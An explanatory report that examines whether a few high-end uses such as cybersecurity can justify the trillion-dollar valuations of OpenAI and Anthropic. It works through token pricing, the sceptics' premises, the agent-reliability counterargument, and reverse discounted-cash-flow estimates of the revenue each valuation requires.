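# Can a few high-end uses such as cybersecurity justify the valuations of frontier AI companies?

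## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI models available at a given time and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend almost entirely on these sales. Google builds frontier models too, but has a large advertising business to fund them. In 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars each, and people disagree about whether the two companies can ever earn enough to justify those valuations.

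Sceptics think that only a few demanding jobs, such as finding flaws in software, are worth the cost of the best model, and that cheaper models will do everything else. Their opponents point to agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, such as a code editor or browser, without a person directing each step. They argue that if companies hand ordinary work to agents, that work will need the best models too.

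### How the companies sell their models

Private users normally pay a flat monthly fee. IntuitionLabs' *Claude pricing* (2025, updated December 2, 2026) lists paid individual plans at $20, $100 and $200. For ChatGPT, eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* lists plans at $8, $20 and $100 upward, with the GPT-6 Astra model included from the $20 plan. Businesses buy seats, which are subscriptions for individual employees, but a seat does not always cover use of the model. Anthropic's self-service contract for large organisations starts at $20 per seat a month, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and the customer pays for metered use on top of that.

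Sellers charge for metered use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. They quote one price per million tokens of input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). Output costs more because, as Rolfes (2026) explains in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the whole model. Charges for agents add up quickly because an agent repeats a cycle of planning, calling a tool and reading the result dozens of times, and each time it rereads a growing record of earlier steps.

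Rolfes's representative attempt at an agent's task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. The table shows what that attempt would cost at late-2026 list prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card enterprise token-based pricing*. The last column is this report's own calculation and ignores discounts for reused input.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of one attempt |
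|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber (approved security customers only) | $20 / $100 | $2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.012 |

Excluding the restricted security model, the most expensive model in the table costs 80 times as much as the cheapest from the same company. Anthropic recommends Fable for "demanding reasoning and long-horizon agentic work" and Haiku for jobs like classification and extraction, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as "built for the hardest end-to-end work". So nobody in this dispute thinks that every task needs the top model, but they disagree about how much paid work does.

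Metered sales are better evidence on that point than subscriptions. A subscriber who stays within a plan's allowance saves nothing by choosing a cheaper model, whereas a metered customer faces the price difference on every request. Sacra reports that metered use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%. The sceptical argument is about access sales, which consist of subscriptions, seats and metered use, and exclude advertising, royalties and ownership stakes.

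### What a valuation is

A valuation is the total value of a company's shares at the price set in a private funding round or on the stock market. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Investors in that round bought about 7% of the company (own calculation), and the price they paid per share was used to value the rest.

That $965 billion is the price of a claim on whatever cash the company generates over many years, not a measure of its current cash or sales. The valuation is justified if that cash gives people who bought at that price a reasonable return. A company can therefore look very expensive relative to this year's profit and still be worth the price if it grows enough. Sceptics and defenders are both making forecasts, so figures on how customers use models today aren't enough to show who is right.

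### How the sceptical case took shape in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model for defensive security work to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

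Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and therefore dangerous. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* adds two commercial reasons. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so it made sense to serve a limited number of customers who could and would pay a lot. Restricting access also made it harder for rivals to train cheap copies on the model's outputs.

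The limited sales of Mythos are weak evidence about demand because Anthropic itself set the limit. They fed the idea of a niche product because Anthropic's best model was on sale to only some fifty organisations, for one line of work. But Anthropic described Mythos as a general-purpose model whose skill in security came from its skill with code. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November the restricted and general versions were the same underlying model at the same price.

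Complaints about cost supported the sceptics' case more strongly. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) repeated a consultant's story of a finance chief who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

The best-known wording of the argument appeared in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or sell access to it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese companies threatened to turn America's prestige models into "expensive niche products". Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers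 choose among hundreds of models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that a cheaper model was good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. An unnamed AI investor predicted that open models would "eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries", with the remaining 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

That 95% is one person's forecast with no date attached, though people have quoted it as a measurement. It is a share of queries, not of spending, and the two can differ a great deal. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens that passed through the company's gateway in June 2026 but accounted for under 4% of the spending.

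Axios also wrote that the valuations at which OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to list their shares depended on frontier AI "remaining scarce, indispensable and lucrative". The investment-research firm New Constructs went further in *The price is not right for Anthropic and OpenAI*, predicting that valuations of about $1 trillion each would "crater" once investors took in how cheap similar open models were. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that by September the companies were themselves competing on cost. Mills thought the price war might hurt margins but found that it was raising demand, so both critics and defenders of the valuations could cite it as evidence.

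### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Most paid work does not need the best model.
2. Cheaper models will do that work.
3. The uses that still need the best model are few.
4. Those uses are too small to support the valuations.

If all four are true, and the companies find no other large source of income, the valuations are too high. Someone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. (Rejecting one does not show that the valuations are right, only that this argument against them fails.)

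"Need" in premise 1 is ambiguous. The best model will nearly always do a task slightly better, but revenue depends on whether the buyer will pay for the difference. Friedman's *Closed Source vs Open Source AI* defines the "monetizable spread" as the part of the capability gap between the best closed and the best open model for which someone will pay a premium. Friedman thinks this spread is shrinking faster than the capability gap itself. Similarly, a high-end use is one in which a buyer will pay much more for the best model than for a slightly weaker one.

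Some usage data supports premise 1. In *Model release exhaustion*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz looked at the most-used models on OpenRouter from November 2025 to May 2026. He counted a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of that week's best on a standard index. About 82% to 85% of the tokens went to models below that threshold. But this data again counts tokens, and it comes from a single marketplace whose customers use it to compare models and prices.

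Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because people often buy better things than they need. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* compares frontier models to the iPhone. It argues that a cheaper phone would do, but the saving isn't worth the small annoyances, and that the returns to quality are even higher at work. Premise 2 holds only if customers switch, whether by choosing a cheaper supplier or through model routing, software that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. How much revenue the original supplier loses also depends on where they go. A customer who moves from Fable to Haiku still pays Anthropic, at an eightieth of the price per token, while one who runs an open-weight model on their own machines pays Anthropic nothing.

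The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is the most doubtful, because it moves from the number of uses to the amount of money involved, and a single use can bring in a great deal of money. Tunguz names two uses, software architecture and security design, as the clearest cases in which the best model is worth its price, but we can't infer from their number how much companies might spend on either.

Premise 4 can also be true for a reason unrelated to the size of the market. Evans (2026) observed in *12 July 2026* that the leading companies overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead. If several top models are about equally good, their makers may have to cut prices even for customers who need a top model.

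### The reply from agents

Defenders of the valuations who argue from agents reject premises 1 and 3.

They dispute premise 1, arguing that an easy job stops being easy when an agent has to do all of it. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90% (own calculation). This exaggerates the effect, since real agents catch some of their mistakes, but it shows how a difference too small to notice in a chat could decide whether an agent is usable.

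Rolfes puts the point in money. The buyer pays for finished work, so the relevant price is

cost per completed task = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *c* is the token cost of one attempt, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *F* is what a failure costs in wasted staff time. Rolfes sets *F* at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. At the prices of July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.60 an attempt and Meta's cheap Muse Spark about $0.13. With success rates of 90% and 75%, a finished task costs $2.56 on Opus and $5.83 on Muse Spark, so the model with the dearer tokens does the cheaper work.

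The result depends on those success rates, which are assumptions. By Rolfes' figures, Muse Spark equals Opus' result if it succeeds 87.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under half of Opus' cost per attempt, comes out at $2.62 if it succeeds 88% of the time. The calculation is therefore a good argument for paying for reliability, but a much weaker one for paying the highest price on the market.

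The case against premise 3 builds on this. If buyers pay extra wherever mistakes are expensive, high-end uses extend beyond a few specialities like security to every department where a wrong answer might reach a customer or a regulator. Rolfes estimates that such work already accounts for slightly more than half of what businesses spend on agents. Agents also use far more tokens than people typing questions do, because, as Stratechery notes, they can run continuously without human involvement. On this view, the companies with the best models gain more kinds of work and sell more tokens for each. Interconnects expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion each within five to ten years, though its case rests on the best models' pricing power across workplace uses in general.

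In the reply, Rolfes mostly doesn't dispute premise 2, accepting that work which tolerates failure, such as drafting and internal search, makes up most of the volume and can go to the cheapest model. The main disagreement is over how much of the money is in work that doesn't tolerate failure, and whether it will stay there as cheap models become more reliable. Rolfes says the analysis would change if large-scale independent tests showed cheap models coming within two percentage points of the premium models' success rate.

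### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Both sides talk about revenue being "concentrated", and they can mean three different things by it.

It may mean that the money comes from only a few kinds of task, for instance if most of it pays for writing software. Premise 3 requires this meaning.

The claim may also mean that revenue comes from few customers. Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated in this sense. Sacra reports that the company's five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that some 11,900 customers supplied 74% over the twelve months to September. Spending across businesses is also lopsided. *AI assistants multi player market*, from sensemaker, cites figures from the payments company Ramp that put the top 1% of firms by AI spending at about $7,449 per employee a month and the median firm at $11.38. Such figures show how much losing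 a large account would hurt, but they show little about how varied the work is, since one large customer may be a software company whose own users do many different things with the model.

The third meaning is that few customers buy the top-priced model, as with Mythos in April. A company can have few such customers and still sell a lot of the next model down. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 but 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5, so a customer who settles for Opus is still buying an expensive model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This shows that customers want new models, but not that they want the most expensive ones, because Anthropic also releases new versions of its cheaper models.

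### Where each premise meets its test

| Premise | What would count against it | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most paid work does not need the best model | On ordinary long tasks, the best models finish the work at a lower total cost | Testing whether agents extend the demand for the best models |
| 2. Cheaper models will do that work | Customers keep buying frontier models for routine jobs | Testing whether cheaper models take over routine work |
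| 3. The uses that still need the best model are few | Spending on the best models spreads across many kinds of task | Finding out where today's revenue comes from; the step on agents for future growth |
| 4. Those uses are too small to support the valuations | High-end uses could bring in the required revenue and leave enough of it as cash | Working out how much revenue a valuation requires; Estimating what cybersecurity and other high-end uses could pay; Checking how much revenue is left after computing costs |

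## Working out how much revenue a valuation requires

Investors pay more for both companies now than they did in the spring. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and reports raising about $93.5 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares at the same price. Several of the seven make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they may have reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares.

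Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since. The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, after peaking at $111.50 (Kitson, *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*, 2026). They fell to roughly $82 within a week but were above $110 by December 1 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). On December 3 they reached a record $123.18, then traded near $120 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

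OpenAI has no public share price, so its valuation has to be taken from funding rounds. In March 2026 it announced a round that valued it at $852 billion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that in October the company cut its target valuation for a new round to $1.25 trillion, with up to $30 billion expected from investors. By November 12 it had raised $15 billion at that valuation, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The best current figure is therefore $1.25 trillion, but it is less firm than the older $852 billion because it rests on press reports and the round may still be open.

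### Why Anthropic has several market values at once

On December 3, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at $118.86 (*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026). The same day, the French site ABC Bourse put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with the shares at $122.14 (*Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). The share prices differ by only 3%, so most of the 40% difference in value comes from different share counts. Dividing value by price gives about 13.2 billion shares for the first report and 18.0 billion for the second (own calculation).

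The larger number is the fully diluted count, which includes stock options and restricted stock (Inquisitr, *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). These are typically part of employees' pay and turn into ordinary shares later. The smaller number presumably covers only existing shares. After Anthropic published its planned price range on November 10, headlines based on that range gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the spread to the share count each headline used.

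The table multiplies four share prices by both counts (own calculation).

| Date | Share price | 13.2 billion shares | 18.0 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 | $83 | $1.10 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| About November 24 | $82 | $1.08 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| December 3 | about $120 | $1.58 trillion | $2.16 trillion |

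A valuation reported in the first two days of trading could therefore be anywhere from about $1.2 trillion (the smaller share count at that evening's lower after-hours price) to about $1.8 trillion without any arithmetic error.

The fully diluted share count is better for judging whether the price is justified, because people who hold options will share in the company's future cash, leaving less for each share than the lower count suggests. The diluted figure overstates the price slightly, since option holders usually pay something to exercise their options. Private funding rounds normally use the diluted count too, so the diluted figure is the right one to compare with May's $965 billion. Anthropic's price on that basis more than doubled in six months, to about $2.2 trillion.

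### From a price back to revenue

A reverse discounted cash flow starts from a company's price and works back to the revenue and profit that would justify it. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, the economist Peterson (2026) gives the fullest public version for OpenAI and Anthropic, calculating the annual revenue each would need ten years on to be worth its spring valuation of $852 billion and $965 billion, respectively.

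The method discounts future money, which is worth less than money today because it may never arrive and because an investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate is the yearly return an investor demands for waiting and taking the risk. At a discount rate of 15%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $25 today, compared with about $39 at 10%.

A company's value is then the sum of all its future cash, each year's amount discounted back to the present. Nobody can forecast every year for ever, so the calculation treats the first ten years one by one and covers the rest with a single term, the continuing value. With a ten-year horizon, Peterson's formula is

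*λP* = Σ *R*ₜ*m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *q* × *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰]

where the sum runs over years *t* = 1 to 10. The left side is the value to justify. On the right are the cash from the ten forecast years and then the cash from every year after that.

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenAI, reference case |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The price of the whole company | $852 billion |
| *λ* | The fraction of that price which the operating business has to justify | 1 |
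| *R*₀ | The annual pace of sales at the start | $24 billion |
| *R*₁₀ | Annual revenue in year ten, which the formula solves for | $1.321 trillion |
| *m*₀, *m*₁₀ | The cash margin at the start and in year ten | −10%, 25% |
| *r* | The discount rate | 15% |
| *g* | Yearly growth of cash after year ten | 2% |
| *q* | The fraction of the continuing value that counts | 1 |

Revenue grows by the same percentage every year, so *R*ₜ = *R*₀(*R*₁₀/*R*₀)^(*t*/10). The cash margin *m*ₜ is the share of revenue left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment, and it rises in a straight line from *m*₀ to *m*₁₀. Peterson takes only the price and the starting sales from observation and assumes everything else.

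By the formula, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten, which requires growth of 49% a year for a decade. The next table shows selected years (own calculation from the formula).

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash that year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | −6.5% | −$2.3 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | 0.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
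| 5 | $178 billion | 7.5% | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| 8 | $593 billion | 18% | $107 billion | $35 billion |
| 10 | $1,321 billion | 25% | $330 billion | $82 billion |
| Years 1–10 together | | | | $211 billion |
| All later years | | | | $640 billion |

The last row is calculated from year ten's cash of $330 billion, which grows 2% to $337 billion in year eleven. A stream of cash that grows at 2% forever, discounted at 15%, is worth next year's amount divided by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.13 here. That gives a value of about $2.6 trillion in year ten. Discounting it back ten years divides it by 4.05 and leaves $640 billion.

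So three quarters of the $852 billion comes from cash that OpenAI would generate after 2036. The same is true of Anthropic, whose reference case needs $1.469 trillion of revenue in year ten and growth of 41% a year. A buyer at these prices is mostly betting that the companies will still be strong and profitable in the late 2030s and beyond, which is hard to count on in a market where the leading model changes every month or two.

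### Which assumptions move the answer

Peterson reruns the calculation with other inputs. The table shows the revenue required in year ten, in trillions of dollars. Most of the sums in the last column are this report's own calculations.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15% discount rate, 25% cash margin | 1.321 | 1.469 | 2.79 |
| Discount rate 10% | 0.571 | 0.638 | 1.21 |
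| Cash margin 40% | 0.797 | 0.879 | 1.68 |
| Discount rate 10% and cash margin 40% | 0.347 | 0.386 | 0.733 |
| Negative cash in years 1–5, none in year 6 | 1.440 | 1.634 | 3.07 |
| Only half the continuing value counts | 2.168 | 2.389 | 4.56 |
| The business has to justify only 75% of the price | 0.982 | 1.090 | 2.07 |

The discount rate affects the required revenue most, even more than raising the margin from 25% to 40%. It enters the continuing value twice, in the division by *r* − *g* and in the discounting over ten years. If cash grows 2% a year after year ten, each dollar of cash in year ten adds about $1.94 to today's value through the continuing value at a 15% discount rate, and $4.92 at a 10% rate (own calculation).

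The choice of discount rate is a judgment. US government bonds paid around 5% in the autumn of 2026, and shares in a young company with huge obligations and fast-moving rivals should offer a good deal more. An investor who accepts 10%, and expects the companies eventually to keep 40 cents of every dollar of revenue as cash, needs their combined revenue to reach $733 billion. An investor who wants 15% and expects 25 cents needs it to reach $2.79 trillion. These two investors could agree on every fact about AI demand in 2026 and still disagree about whether the shares are cheap.

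Early losses raise the revenue OpenAI needs, but by far less than halving the continuing value does. The *Financial Times* reported in September that OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, whereas in the reference case it generates a small surplus over its first five years. When Peterson puts that deficit into the first five years, OpenAI's required revenue rises from $1.321 trillion to $1.632 trillion. Starting sales matter least. Doubling them lowers the required revenue by only 2% to 3%, because higher starting sales make the target easier to reach but barely change it.

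The result also depends somewhat on the assumption of 2% growth for ever. With no growth after year ten, the joint requirement rises to $3.16 trillion in the reference case and $892 billion in the optimistic one. Even this assumes that the cash continues indefinitely at its year-ten level.

Reaching maturity sooner wouldn't help the companies much either. If it took five years instead of ten, the revenue targets would fall to $727 billion and $815 billion, but OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 98% a year and Anthropic's by 77%.

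### What the December prices require

Those figures all use the spring valuations. Peterson also tests valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which were only under discussion in early October. At those valuations, the joint requirement becomes $5.37 trillion in the reference case and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic one.

That test now looks less hypothetical. OpenAI went on to raise money at $1.25 trillion rather than $1.43 trillion, but Anthropic's shares now value it at $2.16 trillion on a fully diluted basis rather than $2 trillion, so the two differences almost cancel out. With the new valuations, the formula gives $5.3 trillion in the reference case and $1.4 trillion in the optimistic one (own calculation).

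A company's share price also covers its cash, which future sales do not have to justify, so subtracting that cash lowers the revenue the companies need. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, puts Anthropic's cash at $114 billion before an offering that he expected to add about $100 billion. Taking $200 billion off Anthropic's price lowers the joint revenue requirement from $5.3 trillion to about $5.0 trillion (own calculation). This adjustment is generous because it ignores debts and the large sums Anthropic has already promised its suppliers of computing capacity.

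Peterson also cautions that the share price in a private funding round can overstate a company's value, a problem that applies mainly to OpenAI. Investors in these rounds often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares can give too high a figure. This is one reason the formula includes *λ*.

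Share prices also move much faster than expectations about 2036 reasonably could. Between about November 24 and December 3, Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to $120. In the reference case, that rise adds about $1.1 trillion to the revenue the company needs in year ten (own calculation). EconoTimes notes that the rise came around the time the shares joined a stock index, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. So it would be a mistake to treat each day's price as a careful estimate of how much AI people will buy.

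### How much of the market that would be

New Constructs, the research firm that predicted the valuations would fall sharply, calculates that $3.6 trillion is about 1.4 times the combined annual revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Those seven companies therefore sell about $2.6 trillion a year between them. The reference requirement for the spring valuations is slightly higher, at $2.79 trillion, but that is in 2036 dollars. With inflation of 2.5% a year, it would be about $2.2 trillion in today's money (own calculation).

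Peterson instead compares the required revenue with what customers might spend on AI. Suppose that people and businesses spend *S* on AI software and services in 2036, including finished work that a supplier does with AI. Model makers receive a fraction *c* of that spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic together receive a fraction *s* of the model makers' share. Their joint revenue is then *S* × *c* × *s*, plus anything they earn outside this market, such as from advertising. The table gives the share of all spending, *c* × *s*, that the two would have to capture if they earned nothing outside this market. The December columns are this report's own calculations.

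| Assumed spending in 2036 | Spring prices, reference | Spring prices, optimistic | December prices, reference | December prices, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% | 267% | 70% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% | 107% | 28% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% | 53% | 14% |

The spending totals are assumptions, and Peterson does not claim that any of them is likely. But a share above 100% is impossible, so the table rules out some combinations. For example, an investor who demands a 15% return, expects a 25% cash margin and believes the whole market will be worth $5 trillion cannot consistently hold both companies at December prices.

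Even shares well below 100% may be out of reach, because *c* could be small. When a law firm uses AI to review contracts, the firm keeps most of what the client pays. If half of all spending reached the model makers, OpenAI and Anthropic would need, at spring prices, 29% of the model makers' revenue in the $5 trillion market in the optimistic case and 112% in the reference case (own calculation).

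The companies could raise *c* by doing more of the finished work themselves, but this would probably lower their margin. Peterson looks at Accenture, a large consulting firm, whose cash after equipment purchases came to about 16% of its revenue in 2025. At ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, the figure was about 35%. Neither figure exactly matches the formula's definition of cash margin, but they suggest that 40% is ambitious even for a company that sells only software, and that a company can't easily combine a consultancy's share of customers' spending with a software firm's margin.

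Peterson imagines that OpenAI has 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business seats in year ten, compared with the 50 million subscribers and 9 million paying business users it reported in February 2026. At his assumed prices, those subscriptions would bring in $52.8 billion a year. If access sales alone are to justify the valuation, metered use would have to supply the rest of the required revenue, which is $295 billion in the optimistic case and $1.269 trillion in the reference case. At least 85% of the revenue (own calculation) would therefore come from metered customers, who have the most to gain from switching to cheaper models. Royalties and stakes in other businesses could reduce the amount needed from metered use.

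### Forecasts that run the other way

An ordinary valuation starts with a forecast and calculates a price from it. Damodaran, a finance professor who publishes valuations of well-known companies, valued Anthropic this way in late October. The company had by then filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. He forecast revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and arrived at a valuation of $1.48 trillion.

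That is almost exactly what Anthropic charged three weeks later, and about 30% below the price in early December. It is also 50% above the spring valuation, although it is based on a third less revenue than the $1.469 trillion in Peterson's reference case. A lower discount rate can explain the difference. With $1 trillion of revenue in year ten and a 25% cash margin, the formula gives a value of about $670 billion at a 15% discount rate and about $1.5 trillion at 10% (own calculation). Damodaran built his own model and may not have used those inputs, but an investor can accept both his price and Peterson's margin by asking for a return of 10% instead of 15%.

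Damodaran distinguishes valuing a company, which means estimating the cash it will produce, from pricing it, which means estimating what others will pay, often by applying a multiple to a popular measure. He expected investors to price both OpenAI and Anthropic on their run-rate revenue. He offered his valuation as a check on that pricing and invited readers to substitute their own assumptions.

New Constructs comes out far lower. As Dina reports, it tested three cases in early October, when people expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion:

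- To be worth $2 trillion, Anthropic would have to keep 10% of revenue as after-tax operating profit at once, and grow by 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and 56% a year from 2028 to 2035. Revenue would reach $3.6 trillion and profit $358 billion, about twice what Nvidia earned over the previous year.
- With growth of 36% a year from 2028, the company would be worth $1.1 trillion.
- With growth of 20% a year from 2028, and a margin that improves to 20% over ten years, it would be worth $144 billion. Profit in 2035 would be $89 billion, which implies revenue of about $445 billion (own calculation).

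The $3.6 trillion figure is so high largely because it assumes a thin margin. At the same $2 trillion price, Peterson's optimistic case needs only $820 billion of annual revenue, because it assumes that 40% of revenue, or $328 billion, ends up as cash. That is close to New Constructs' $358 billion, although the measures differ somewhat because operating profit does not deduct all the money a growing company has to invest. So at this price the two calculations nearly agree on how much Anthropic must eventually earn each year, but differ by a factor of four on the revenue this requires.

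The $144 billion case is harder to reconcile with the others. In Peterson's optimistic case, $386 billion of revenue is enough to justify a value of $965 billion. New Constructs assumes Anthropic will have more revenue than that, yet values it at less than a sixth as much. Halving the margin explains some of the gap. But profit of $89 billion a year, growing at 2% after year ten, would by itself be worth about $170 billion today at a 15% discount rate and $440 billion at 10% (own calculation). New Constructs must therefore be subtracting a lot for early losses, investment or debts. The case also assumes that growth falls to 20% as soon as 2028, which would be an abrupt change for a company whose revenue rose more than tenfold in a year. It is a reasonable description of what happens if competition removes both the growth and the margins, but a poor central estimate.

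PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, finds that the $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, the last year it considers, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. Gross margin deducts the direct cost of serving customers, but not the cost of research, training new models, staff or taxes. If it falls below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value drops by 70% to 81%. PitchBook's estimate requires much faster early growth than Peterson's reference path, on which Anthropic would have only about $190 billion of revenue after four years (own calculation). A company could therefore be far behind PitchBook's timetable and still be comfortably on Peterson's.

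Another approach is to fix the price and calculate the buyer's return. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors assumes that a buyer pays $2 trillion for Anthropic and that, after next year, its revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a comparable size. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, which assumes that the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 continues, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a government bond pays. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's detailed accounts go back only a few quarters, so its record is consistent with either revenue figure.

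The table sets the calculations for Anthropic side by side.

| Source | Value | Revenue it rests on | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 20%, operating profit after tax |
| Peterson, optimistic | $965 billion | $386 billion in year ten | 40%, cash |
| Peterson, reference | $965 billion | $1.469 trillion in year ten | 25%, cash |
| PitchBook | $965 billion | $345–450 billion in 2030 | 40–50%, gross |
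| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 | |
| New Constructs, highest case | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10%, operating profit after tax |

Much of this disagreement is about how much of its revenue Anthropic will keep and how large a return its owners demand for waiting, rather than whether AI will be widely useful. Every row, including the one that values the company at $144 billion, assumes that its revenue will be several times what it was in 2026. Sceptics have a natural argument for lower margins, since cheap rivals push down prices. The return demanded depends on the investor.

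### Are these calculations worth anything?

The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou thinks forecasts of this kind are empty. He makes the point in the title of a November 2026 article, *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion? My Valuation Is Under $1 Billion*.

The figures above give the objection some support. Peterson's published data contains 648 combinations of assumptions, and modest changes to two assumptions change the required revenue by a factor of almost four. New Constructs' lower two cases differ by nearly $1 trillion because one uses a growth rate of 20% a year and the other 36%. A forecaster with this much freedom can produce almost any value, and giving it to three significant figures makes it look more precise than it is. Damodaran expects both optimists and pessimists to call him hopelessly wrong.

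The objection is strongest against a forward valuation, which depends on predictions of growth rates and margins. A reverse calculation works out what someone who pays a given price has to believe, without predicting revenue or estimating what the company is worth. The result holds whether or not the belief is sensible. Given the growth path and 2% growth afterwards, a valuation of $852 billion at a 15% return and a 25% cash margin requires about $1.3 trillion of revenue in year ten.

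Someone still has to choose the inputs, though, and the word "reference" can make 15% and 25% sound like findings when they are choices. A writer could quote only the $2.79 trillion to alarm readers, or only the $733 billion to reassure them. The calculation is informative when it comes with its range and when other evidence can narrow the inputs. Accounts will show the cash margin each year, and the price gap between strong and weak models will show whether the best ones keep their pricing power. The discount rate and the cash after 2036 will remain matters of judgement.

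The low end, $733 billion a year for the two companies combined, is the more useful figure for the sceptical argument. If high-end uses could not plausibly bring in that much, they could not justify even the spring prices on the most favourable assumptions in Peterson's main comparison. The December prices would need nearly twice as much revenue.

### Common errors

Several mistakes turn up repeatedly in arguments about these valuations.

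- Treating run-rate revenue as annual revenue. Anthropic's sales in October ran at about $81 billion a year, according to Kitson, but it took in $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports. A value of $2.16 trillion is 27 times the first figure and 49 times the second scaled to a full year (own calculation).
- Confusing kinds of margin. PitchBook's 40% gross margin and Peterson's 40% cash margin look alike, but a company with the first may have no cash left at all after it has paid for research, training and staff.
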